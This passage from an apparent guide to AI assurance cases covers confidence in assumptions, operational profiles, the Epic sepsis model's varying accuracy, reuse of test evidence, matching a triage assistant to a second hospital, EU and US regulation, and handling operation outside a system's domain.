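- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Herd and colleagues treat an assumption as a condition on its claim. The claim "the assistant is safe" becomes "the assistant is safe if nurses have three minutes". The author can pass this condition up to the claims above, or combine it with an opinion about the assumption to get a single unconditional result. In the second case, the method marks the assumption as used so nobody discounts for it twice.

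In their worked example, the evidence is good but imperfect. If the assumption holds, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even perfect evidence would raise the belief only to 0.86, because each step of reasoning adds some uncertainty.

Doubt about the assumption then lowers confidence in the claim, as a simplified calculation shows. If half of the uncertainty counts as belief, the claim has a probability of about 0.85 when the assumption holds. Herd and colleagues also test an assumption with a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1, which has a probability of 0.65 by the same rule. If the claim fails whenever the assumption does, its probability falls to 0.65 × 0.85, or about 0.55.

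In the simplified calculation, an assumption that nobody has checked would leave the claim with a probability of about 0.42, while one known to be false would reduce it to zero. Herd and colleagues blur this distinction in one of their tests, which they label "Full Uncertainty" although its numbers represent total disbelief.

The formulas can also mislead when an assumption covers every case. Suppose nurses had their three minutes throughout 18 of 20 sampled shifts. The formulas give a belief of 0.82, but the other two shifts show that "at least three minutes for every case" is false. The hospital would have to reword the assumption, for example to cover 90% of shifts, and argue separately for the rest.

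Herd and colleagues acknowledge that experts must supply many of the numbers, and that some operations require independent evidence, which is often unavailable when several tests use the same data. The final figure is therefore less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. The method is probably more useful for comparing assumptions. An author can lower confidence in one assumption at a time, see which has the largest effect on the top claim, and check that one first. If another hospital may use the case, the author should also keep the conditional version so that staff there can see which assumptions they must check themselves.

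## Checking that the evidence was gathered in the same context

Evidence in an assurance case can be accurate and still not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose a supplier reports that its triage assistant proposed the right category for 99% of patients. That figure depends on which patients were in the test, who wrote their notes, and how the right category was decided. An author who cites it for another hospital has to show that these conditions are similar there, or work out how the differences affect the figure.

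### The operational profile

A context statement mostly sets limits, such as "patients aged 18 or over". Two hospitals can stay within the same limits and still treat very different mixes of patients, because the limits don't show how often each kind of patient arrives. In software engineering, an operational profile records how often each kind of input or situation occurs in use. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) advises testers to choose test cases in the same proportions as the profile, so that the failure rate in testing matches the rate in use.

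Testers sometimes have good reason to use other proportions. In one of Musa and Ackerman's examples, the testers save time by avoiding repetitive cases, and the software fails twice as often in testing as it is expected to in operation. This does no harm if the test report includes the factor of two.

If an analyst divides the inputs into groups that don't overlap, the overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

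overall failure rate = w<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>f<sub>k</sub>

Here w<sub>i</sub> is the share of inputs that belong to group *i*, and f<sub>i</sub> is the failure rate in that group.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum with success rates, and its results show how much the shares can matter. GPT-4o, now an old model, was the best of four models at yes/no questions about short passages, with 90.9% correct, and the worst at high-school reading questions, with 55.2%. A user could expect about 87% correct answers if nine in ten questions were of the first kind and the rest of the second, but about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

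Users can't judge how reliable a model will be from its benchmark score unless their questions resemble the benchmark's. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they weighted each group by the size of its dataset. They warn against doing this for a real deployment.

### One assistant at two hospitals

Suppose testers divide the triage assistant's patients into three groups and count a failure whenever the assistant proposes too low a category. Anyone interviewed through an interpreter goes into the third group, however many conditions they have. The failure rates are invented and replace the flat 2% used earlier.

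| Group | Failure rate | Share at Hospital A | Contribution at A | Share at Hospital B | Contribution at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single complaint | 0.5% | 80% | 0.40% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Several conditions | 2% | 18% | 0.36% | 30% | 0.60% |
| Interview through an interpreter | 10% | 2% | 0.20% | 20% | 2.00% |
| All patients | | 100% | **0.96%** | 100% | **2.85%** |

The assistant fails about three times as often at Hospital B, although the model is the same. If each hospital sees 200 patients a day, the assistant fails about twice a day at Hospital A and nearly six times a day at Hospital B. A day without any failures would occur about once a week at Hospital A and about once a year at Hospital B.

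Interpreted interviews cause about a fifth of the failures at Hospital A and 70% at Hospital B. Hospital A's context statement has no entry for interpreters, an easy omission when only four patients a day need one.

Hospital B could not do this calculation if the supplier published only the overall failure rate of 0.96%. It needs the failure rate for each group and the number of cases each rate is based on. It can calculate each group's share of its cases from its own records.

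### What a test without failures proves

A small test can easily miss a high failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*. This bound is about 4.9% after 60 cases without a failure and about 1% after 300.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what 95% confidence in such a bound means. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of that length would have had at most a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the assessor believed before the test.

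A trial of 60 patients at Hospital B would have about an 18% chance of finding no failures, even though the assistant fails there 2.85% of the time. A manager could easily take that result as proof that the assistant works well.

The mix of test cases matters as much as their number. If 300 test cases follow Hospital A's proportions, only six involve an interpreter. Even if none of the 300 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for interpreter cases is 39%. The test therefore supports an overall failure rate below 1% at Hospital A but cannot rule out a rate of nearly 8% at Hospital B.

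The testers could instead take 100 cases from each group. If none failed, the worst case for Hospital B would drop to about 1.5%, while Hospital A's would rise to 2.4%. A supplier that plans to sell to many hospitals should probably choose equal groups, because it doesn't know its customers' proportions. Equal groups would also almost certainly expose the 10% failure rate, whereas six interpreted interviews have about an even chance of missing it.

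All these calculations rest on assumptions that the assurance case should state:

- **Each group has the same failure rate at both hospitals.** This may be false if Hospital A's interpreters stand beside the patient and Hospital B's are on the telephone.
- **The cases are independent.** If one careful nurse wrote 50 of the 60 notes, the test contains less information than its size suggests. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.
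- **The system and the shares stay the same.** A new prompt changes the failure rates, and a flu epidemic changes the mix of patients.
- **Somebody can recognise a failure.** Doctors may disagree about the right category, and a patient who was placed too low may recover without anyone noticing.

The second assumption is especially doubtful for a model that remembers earlier work. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a new session, which excludes most agents. The triage assistant comes closer to meeting this condition if it reads each note separately.

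### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model shows how much results can differ between settings. Epic, which sells medical record software, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the outside test that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others published in 2021. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, from December 2018 to October 2019, with records of who developed sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

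Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Singh attributed the difference in results to how each team tested the model rather than to the change of hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the public health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. The context of a test result therefore includes how the testers defined the outcome and when they stopped counting predictions.

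The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. A later warning is of little use if the doctor already suspects sepsis.

The Epic sepsis model's performance also differs between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, with results from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

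Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. Results for the first version therefore don't show how well the second performs, although more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

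The new version's performance still depends on where it is used. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use a threshold of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. The model also cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases began during that period. Wong and colleagues left those cases out, so 60% overstates the share of all sepsis cases the model would catch. All four sites had adjusted the model beforehand, so the results don't show how well it works in a hospital that skips this step.

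Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, separated the effect of the sepsis definition from the effect of the hospital. They ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and evaluated the same scores against three official definitions. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

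The mix of patients mattered as well. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was 0.92 for people who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those who were admitted. People who went home made up 68% of encounters, and very few of them had sepsis. A hospital that wants the tool for admitted patients should therefore look at the 0.75. A hospital with a different mix of patients cannot calculate its overall AUROC by reweighting the two groups' figures, as it could with failure rates, because an AUROC also compares patients from different groups.

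### The same answer for different users

In the sepsis studies, the score changed with the definition of the outcome. For a chatbot that gives advice, the score can change with who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They based the questions on Reddit posts and worded them so that anyone might ask them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, heavy debt, a chronic illness and little support.

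Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability they scored 5 to 6, so the ratings without a profile were, if anything, slightly too low for them.

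An average over all users could hide this, just as a single detection rate for "people" could hide the shuttle's trouble with children.

Users might solve the problem by describing themselves in their questions, so Kempermann and colleagues tested that too. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. In one version they started with the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in the other with those regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The order made no significant difference. The average rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but ratings without a profile were still about a point higher.

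The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact scores. No human experts checked the ratings, and o3 may have marked answers down just because a profile described somebody in difficulty. The study also covered only single questions, whereas a real chatbot can ask follow-ups or remember earlier conversations. Even so, a developer who cites a safety score for a public chatbot should say which users the raters had in mind.

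### Carrying old evidence into a new context

When the context changes, assessors often either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for something in between, building on the 2020 work by Zhao and colleagues. In their example, a driverless car operates in one city in winter and then in summer, with no change to the car. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

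- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in winter.
- There is the same chance that it does so in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

The third belief has some support, because difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs. The method covers all of them and gives the lowest confidence that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios, so the assessor doesn't have to defend a particular distribution.

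After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the published confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 0.899. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and report that the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates.

The confidence figures seem too high, however. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. This fits the stated beliefs, but 200 failure-free summer scenarios would then give a confidence of only 0.827, below the supposed minimum of 0.844. A similar check with the winter evidence gives about 0.847 instead of 0.899. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so readers can't easily find the source of the difference. By either calculation, the winter evidence raises confidence, but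 by much less than its volume suggests.

To use the method, the assessor must also have good reason to think the new context is no worse than the old one. Hospital B has ten times Hospital A's share of interpreted interviews, so it cannot use the method to rely on Hospital A's overall record, though Hospital A could rely on Hospital B's. The system must also stay the same, and extending the method to software updates is still future work.

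Even where the method applies, the assessor has to choose the 90%, because no formula yet turns a comparison of 14% and 9% into a degree of belief. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues hope to base such a formula on a measure from *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025). The measure compares the mix of scenarios in a test suite with the mix expected in use. It gives a range instead of a single number because nobody knows the true mix exactly.

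Hospital B can still reuse some of the evidence, one patient group at a time. If it can argue that its patients with a single complaint resemble Hospital A's and that its nurses write similar notes, it can keep the 0.5% figure for that group and weight it by the group's share of its own patients. It can do the same for patients with several conditions, and spend most of its testing budget on interpreted interviews. At 40 interpreted interviews a day, it could collect 300 cases in about eight days.

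## Checking a proposed deployment against the case

When a supplier offers a system that already has an assurance case, the buyer needs to know which of the case's claims still hold in the new setting. ISO 26262 calls for a similar check when a company buys a ready-made car part, but only against the assumptions in the supplier's manual. A hospital adopting an AI system can also differ from the original setting in ways that no manual covers.

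### The matching procedure

The person making the comparison can work through six steps:

1. List every condition the case relies on. Include context and assumptions attached higher up the argument or in a supplier's module, and the conditions of the tests. If the testers used only notes in English, that is a condition even if nobody recorded it as one.
2. Describe the new deployment in the same terms and units. Nobody can compare "busy at night" with "three minutes per case".
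3. Describe the deployment again without looking at the case, for instance by following a few patients through a shift. Add a row for anything the case doesn't mention.
4. Mark each row as inside, outside or not stated.
5. Treat "not stated" as outside until somebody has argued otherwise in writing.
6. For each gap, restrict the deployment, add evidence and argument, or refuse.

The third step is the easiest to skip. For example, a checklist copied from Hospital A's context statement would not prompt Hospital B to mention its interpreters.

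The fifth step is practical, even though every building has countless features that no case mentions, because the written argument can be short for features that matter little. For example, one sentence is enough for the colour of the walls, but the presence of interpreters needs a test.

A nurse who works nights should help with the marking, along with someone who understands the case. The supplier can answer questions but has an interest in the result. If the case contains only placeholders, like the "deployment Y" in Google DeepMind's scheming case, the comparison can't go past the first step until the developer describes the deployment.

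### Hospital B, row by row

Suppose the supplier of the triage assistant offers it to Hospital B, along with Hospital A's case. The first nine rows come from Hospital A's context statement, and the last comes from the third step.

| Condition in the case | Situation at Hospital B | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 18 or over who are not pregnant | same limits | inside |
| Notes written by triage nurses in Hospital A's record system | triage nurses use a different record system | outside |
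| Vital signs entered before the assistant reads the note | the record system sends each note when the nurse first saves it | outside |
| Oximeters checked on darker skin | nobody has looked into it | not stated |
| One fixed model version, prompt and set of examples | the supplier has updated the model | outside |
| A nurse confirms every proposal and has at least three minutes per case | true by day; at night one nurse covers several bays | inside by day, outside at night |
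| A nurse triages the patient unaided if there is no valid category | same procedure | inside |
| The assistant cannot change the queue | depends on permissions that nobody has tested | not stated |
| About 200 patients a day, for twelve months | about 200 a day; five of the twelve months have passed | inside for seven months |
| No entry | one interview in five goes through an interpreter | not stated |

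"Not stated" covers two situations here. Hospital A's team never considered interpreters. It did set conditions for the oximeters and the queue, but Hospital B hasn't yet checked whether it meets them.

Marking one row at a time can hide how problems combine. If Hospital B's interpreters work by telephone at night, the nurse has to manage a slower conversation while also watching the other bays. The team should therefore also consider the problem rows together.

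### Which gaps evidence can close

| Gap | Can evidence alone close it? | What Hospital B could do | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters | only if the failure rate turns out to be low enough | test on its own interpreted interviews; if the rate is high, change how nurses record them | nurses triage these patients unaided |
| Night staffing | no | add a nurse at night, then check the timestamps | switch the assistant off at night |
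| Record system | no | hold each note until it contains vital signs, then test on local notes | do not start |
| Updated model | yes, if the new version does well enough | run both versions on the same notes | keep the old version, if the supplier allows it |
| Oximeters | yes, if they pass | check them and replace any that read too high | do not start |
| Queue permissions | yes, if the test passes | try to change the queue from the assistant's account | do not start |

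A new record system may look like a minor difference. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an argument by analogy that treats a difference as minor. The developers of a new diagnostic tool infer that it is safe because it has the same model and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface differs.

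Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that such analogies weaken as systems or contexts diverge. At Hospital B, the interface is the hazard because the assistant would read notes without pulse or blood pressure readings. Tests could measure the resulting harm but not prevent it. After changing the record system, the hospital still needs tests on local notes, because nurses there may record different information in a different form.

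Testing the model cannot fix the problem with the night shift either. Suppose six patients arrive per hour and each needs three minutes of the nurse's time. That is only 18 minutes in total, but if three patients arrive within five minutes while the nurse is in another bay, at least one will have to wait or get less than three minutes.

The supplier's figure for interpreted interviews is a 10% failure rate, but Hospital B may do better if its interpreters are better. If its own tests also show 10%, more testing alone won't help. The hospital would have to make a change, such as having nurses type the interpreter's full account instead of a summary, and then test again. If it leaves out patients who need interpreters, the expected failure rate for the rest is about 1.1%, close to Hospital A's 0.96%.

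Hospital B should also find out how often its nurses place such patients too low without the assistant. Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe a similar comparison for a government system in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who scored tenders. Pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of a human and the model 2.8%. The test used 200 synthetic tenders. Its figures measure agreement, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Hospital B could do better by comparing each placement with how ill the patient turned out to be.

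A restriction has to work even when staff are busy. If the assistant runs unless the nurse ticks a box marked "interpreter", it will run for an excluded patient whenever the nurse forgets to tick the box. It would be safer for the assistant to stay off until the nurse records that no interpreter was needed.

Restrictions can also leave an assistant too limited to be worth buying. If 70% of the hospital's 200 daily patients arrive by day and a fifth of those need interpreters, an assistant restricted to daytime patients who don't need interpreters would handle about 112 patients a day. That may be useful, but if the hospital wanted the assistant mainly to relieve the night nurse, the restricted version won't do that, and the hospital should refuse it.

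### What should reopen the case

The completed table describes Hospital B on the day the team filled it in. The hospital should reopen the case when:

- a listed condition changes, for example because the department starts treating 16-year-olds or buys new oximeters
- the mix of patients shifts, even if every patient is still within the limits
- the supplier changes the model, the prompt or a filter
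- somebody changes a system that feeds the assistant or uses its output
- an incident, a near miss or a monitored figure contradicts a claim
- researchers elsewhere report a failure that could also happen here
- the case reaches its expiry date

People can easily miss a change in a connected system, because the assured system stays the same. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets its alarm limits partly from that estimate, with looser limits for low-risk patients so that staff hear fewer false alarms.

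The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned for this update and followed its procedure. But the ward system now receives scores that may lie outside the range its developers validated, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Hospital B would face the same problem if its bed-management software used the assistant's categories.

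The author can reopen a case without redoing all of it, by following the links from the changed condition to the claims that depend on it and rechecking only those. Schnurr notes that EU product guidance likewise doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. Rechecking only the affected claims saves a lot of work when a hospital replaces its oximeters, but much less after a model update, because nobody can tell from the outside which answers have changed.

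### When the supplier updates the model

Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. The owner of the application then can't freeze the version it assured, as an aircraft maker can freeze certified software. They propose an argument pattern whose top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The claim has four supports:

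- The developers followed a formal change procedure, including a way to return to the old version.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests.
- Safety indicators from live use stay within limits set in advance.
- Records show that somebody revalidated the system and approved the revised case.

The second support is weak because a small trial rarely shows a statistically significant difference. Suppose Hospital B tries each version on 50 interpreted interviews, and the old version fails 5 times and the new one 10 times. This difference would not be significant under a standard statistical test, although the failure rate may have doubled.

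Another pattern from Lee, Zhu and colleagues uses a better criterion. The developers decide beforehand how much worse the new system may be, then must show with a stated confidence that it stays within that margin. In the example of 50 interviews per version, the new version could be up to about 22 percentage points worse, at 95% confidence. For a margin of three points, Hospital B would need roughly 540 interviews per version, even if both versions failed exactly 10% of the time. At 40 a day, the total of about 1,080 interviews would take nearly four weeks to collect. Giving both versions the same notes would probably cut this to two weeks or less.

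The hospital should also compare each new version with the one in the original case. If each update is allowed to be up to three percentage points worse than the last, five updates could raise a 10% failure rate to 25%.

All this assumes the hospital hears about the update. Its contract should therefore name the model version, require notice of any change, and give the hospital time to test the new version before the supplier withdraws the old one. If the supplier refuses, the hospital can run a fixed set of old notes through the assistant every night and investigate when the answers change. This is a poor substitute for notice, because the new version may already have triaged a day's patients before the hospital detects the change.

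### Leaving the stated use under EU law

The EU's AI Act gives legal weight to parts of the context description. *Article 3* of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. It sets the purpose through its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A condition that appears only in an assurance case the customer never sees may not count as part of the intended purpose, so the provider should copy the case's limits into the instructions.

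Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the instructions require nurses to check every proposal, a nurse who accepts them unread on a busy night seems a clear example. The supplier can't ignore this behaviour just because its instructions forbid it.

An organisation that uses a system is normally a deployer, with lighter duties than the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which it becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

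- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a system that is already high-risk and stays so.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The triage assistant is probably high-risk from the start. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes systems that prioritise emergency-department patients without clinically assessing them. A system that does assess patients may count as a medical device, according to draft guidance quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). It is then high-risk if device law requires an independent body to approve it.

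For Hospital B, the question is therefore whether it has made a substantial modification, meaning a change to the system that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Rewriting the prompt to suit local notes might qualify. Using the assistant for more interpreted interviews is a less clear case, because nobody has changed the system.

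Schnurr discusses a similar problem, using the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds video analysis and also uses the software to decide promotions, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only extends the software to applicants for all its jobs, it is uncertain whether that counts as one. Schnurr wants guidance that gives examples of changes that are substantial modifications and changes that are not.

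A provider whose original assessment covered planned model updates can make those updates later without starting the assessment again. But if it promises to cover every record system and language, it needs evidence for all of them.

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider must cooperate. Since the amendments of July 2026, this can include supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The duty to cooperate doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

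That exception matters most for general-purpose models. A hospital that built its own triage tool on a general chat system would change the purpose and become the provider. Schnurr is less sure about staff who use a general assistant to summarise documents for a decision they make themselves, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. (The think tank CERRE published Schnurr's paper in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

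The chat system's own developer may also have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows a nurse using the system for triage.

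These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. Duties for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. EU device law already applies, so an assistant that counts as a medical device must comply with that law now.

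### American device law and UN vehicle rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices according to their "intended use". It defines this as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the label. Advertising and other statements can also be evidence of that intent. A device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because the company knows that doctors use it in another way. But a company that starts to promote a major new use generally needs the FDA to review the device again. Doctors may lawfully use a device outside its label, so a hospital can't assume that the assurance case covers a use just because it is legal.

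UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. Such a system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate the two directions of traffic. It must recognise when it is reaching its limits and ask the driver to take over.

The UN rules of June 2026 for driverless vehicles leave more to the manufacturer, which sets the operational design domain (ODD) and argues that the vehicle is safe within it. The new regulation could not take effect before the end of 2026, because countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of it. A car can often detect that it has left a permitted road, but Hospital B's assistant can't detect that its nurse is in another bay, so the hospital has to enforce that limit itself.

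### Who may accept a remaining mismatch

Even after tests and restrictions, Hospital B will differ somewhat from the setting in the assurance case. Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the supplier and the manager who wants the assistant both have an incentive to say yes.

The question of who should decide is central to a framework from van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*. They write about robots that keep learning after release, and argue that no developer can make such a robot fit human values completely. They therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, and set three requirements:

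- The risk is limited. This depends on likelihood and severity, but also on how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible.
- The risk is justified. This depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress.
- People can revise the judgement when circumstances change.

Under their proposal, a group that includes practitioners, regulators, ethicists and other stakeholders decides what to do when a robot doesn't match its setting. The group starts from the developers' account of what the robot can and cannot do, lists what could go wrong in this setting, and estimates how likely and how serious each problem is. It can then accept the risk, rule out the deployment, or say what would have to improve before the robot is deployed.

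The group may also decide to change the setting to suit the robot. Van Lier and colleagues would allow this only if the robot is the preferred option for a valuable job, because such changes can create extra work and restrict staff. Hospital B should apply that test before it rearranges its night shift for the robot.

The requirement to justify the risk seems the most useful for Hospital B. Patients who need interpreters are a fifth of its patients but would suffer about 70% of the assistant's failures. They are also the least likely to hear about the decision or to complain afterwards. A purchasing committee that looked only at the overall rate of 2.85% could accept the risk without noticing that it falls mostly on these patients. The group should therefore include an interpreter and somebody who can speak for these patients, as well as a night nurse and an emergency doctor.

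The requirement to limit the risk is harder to apply. Van Lier and colleagues write that a low probability does not make an irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out any triage assistant, since a patient it places too low may die. It would also rule out triage by nurses, who make the same kind of mistake. Hospital B needs to compare the assistant with its present service, and should do so separately for patients who need interpreters, so that shorter waits for everyone else don't hide a worse service for them.

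Van Lier and colleagues don't specify who would supervise the process or what happens when the group disagrees, and they leave systems based on language models to future work. In a hospital, one named person should probably make the final decision after hearing the group. That person needs to have the authority to refuse the deployment and no stake in the purchase. The record should include the reasons for the decision, any dissent and a date for the next review.

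## Detecting and handling operation outside the context

A deployment that matches its assurance case can leave the stated context within a day. A shuttle approved for rain may encounter snow, or a triage nurse may go home ill and leave one colleague to cover every bay. The claims about operation inside the context then no longer apply, but the system can still hurt people, so the case needs a separate argument about operation outside the context.

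The seventh stage of the SACE guidance from Hawkins and colleagues covers this argument. They describe several ways in which a system can end up working autonomously outside its operational domain model (ODM):

- The surroundings change without warning, as when a flash flood covers a road.
- The system misses the boundary or recognises it too late.
- The boundary is vague. A farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow has no rule for sleet.
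- The system recognises the boundary but has nobody to hand over to, or hands over too slowly.

### Hazards beyond the boundary

The developers first describe the conditions the system may meet just outside the ODM, perhaps in a table that compares them with those inside. They then use a technique such as HAZOP or STPA to look for hazards. For example, a storm may blow a drone out to sea and cut its contact with the base station. If the drone's usual emergency response is to land, it will land in the water.

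Hawkins and colleagues don't expect this analysis to be exhaustive, so it makes sense to start with the limits the system is most likely to cross. For the office robot, that means the stairway beside its route, and for the triage assistant, a night with one nurse on duty or a note without vital signs.

### Recognising the boundary

A system's sensors rarely measure exactly what the ODM specifies, so developers have to decide how the system will interpret the boundary. In one of the guidance's examples, a car may drive only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car uses its wiper sensor as a proxy and treats the wipers' switch to rapid as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the ODM's limit.

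For example, a drone is allowed to fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but it checks only that the average wind is below 12 km/h. An average wind of 11 km/h with gusts of 25 km/h would pass this check but exceed the gust limit. The developers would need wind records showing that this hardly ever happens, or a sensor that measures gusts.

The developers then examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, the system may recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it or report it by mistake, or keep its conclusion for too long or too short a time. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding simulation and analysis.

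### Moving in and out

The next step is to build a transition model, which lists every way the system can move between autonomous and human control, inside and outside the ODM. The table applies the model to the triage assistant, for which "autonomous" means switched on.

| Change | Assessment in the guidance | Example at Hospital A |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the ODM while still autonomous | higher risk; should be temporary | one of two nurses goes home and the assistant stays on |
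| Hands over to a person | safe if the handover succeeds in time | the assistant switches off and the nurse triages unaided |
| Returns to the ODM while still autonomous | should be safe | a replacement nurse arrives |
| Resumes autonomous operation inside the ODM | normal | the day shift switches the assistant on |
| Starts autonomous operation outside the ODM | should never happen | somebody switches it on while one nurse is covering every bay |

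Handing over too readily can also be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that steers itself where the channel is wide enough and gives control to the crew where it narrows. The ship could keep control for too long in a narrow stretch, or give up control in a wide one when the crew aren't ready. Choosing a route with wider channels would avoid some of these handovers.

### The minimum-risk strategy

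A minimum-risk strategy sets out how the system should respond outside the ODM to minimise danger. Sometimes the system can return to the ODM, as when a robotic submarine that has sunk too deep rises. A car in weather outside its ODM can't rely on this because it can't change the weather. Spacecraft have "safe modes" for such situations, in which they turn their solar panels to the sun, point an antenna at the ground and listen for commands.

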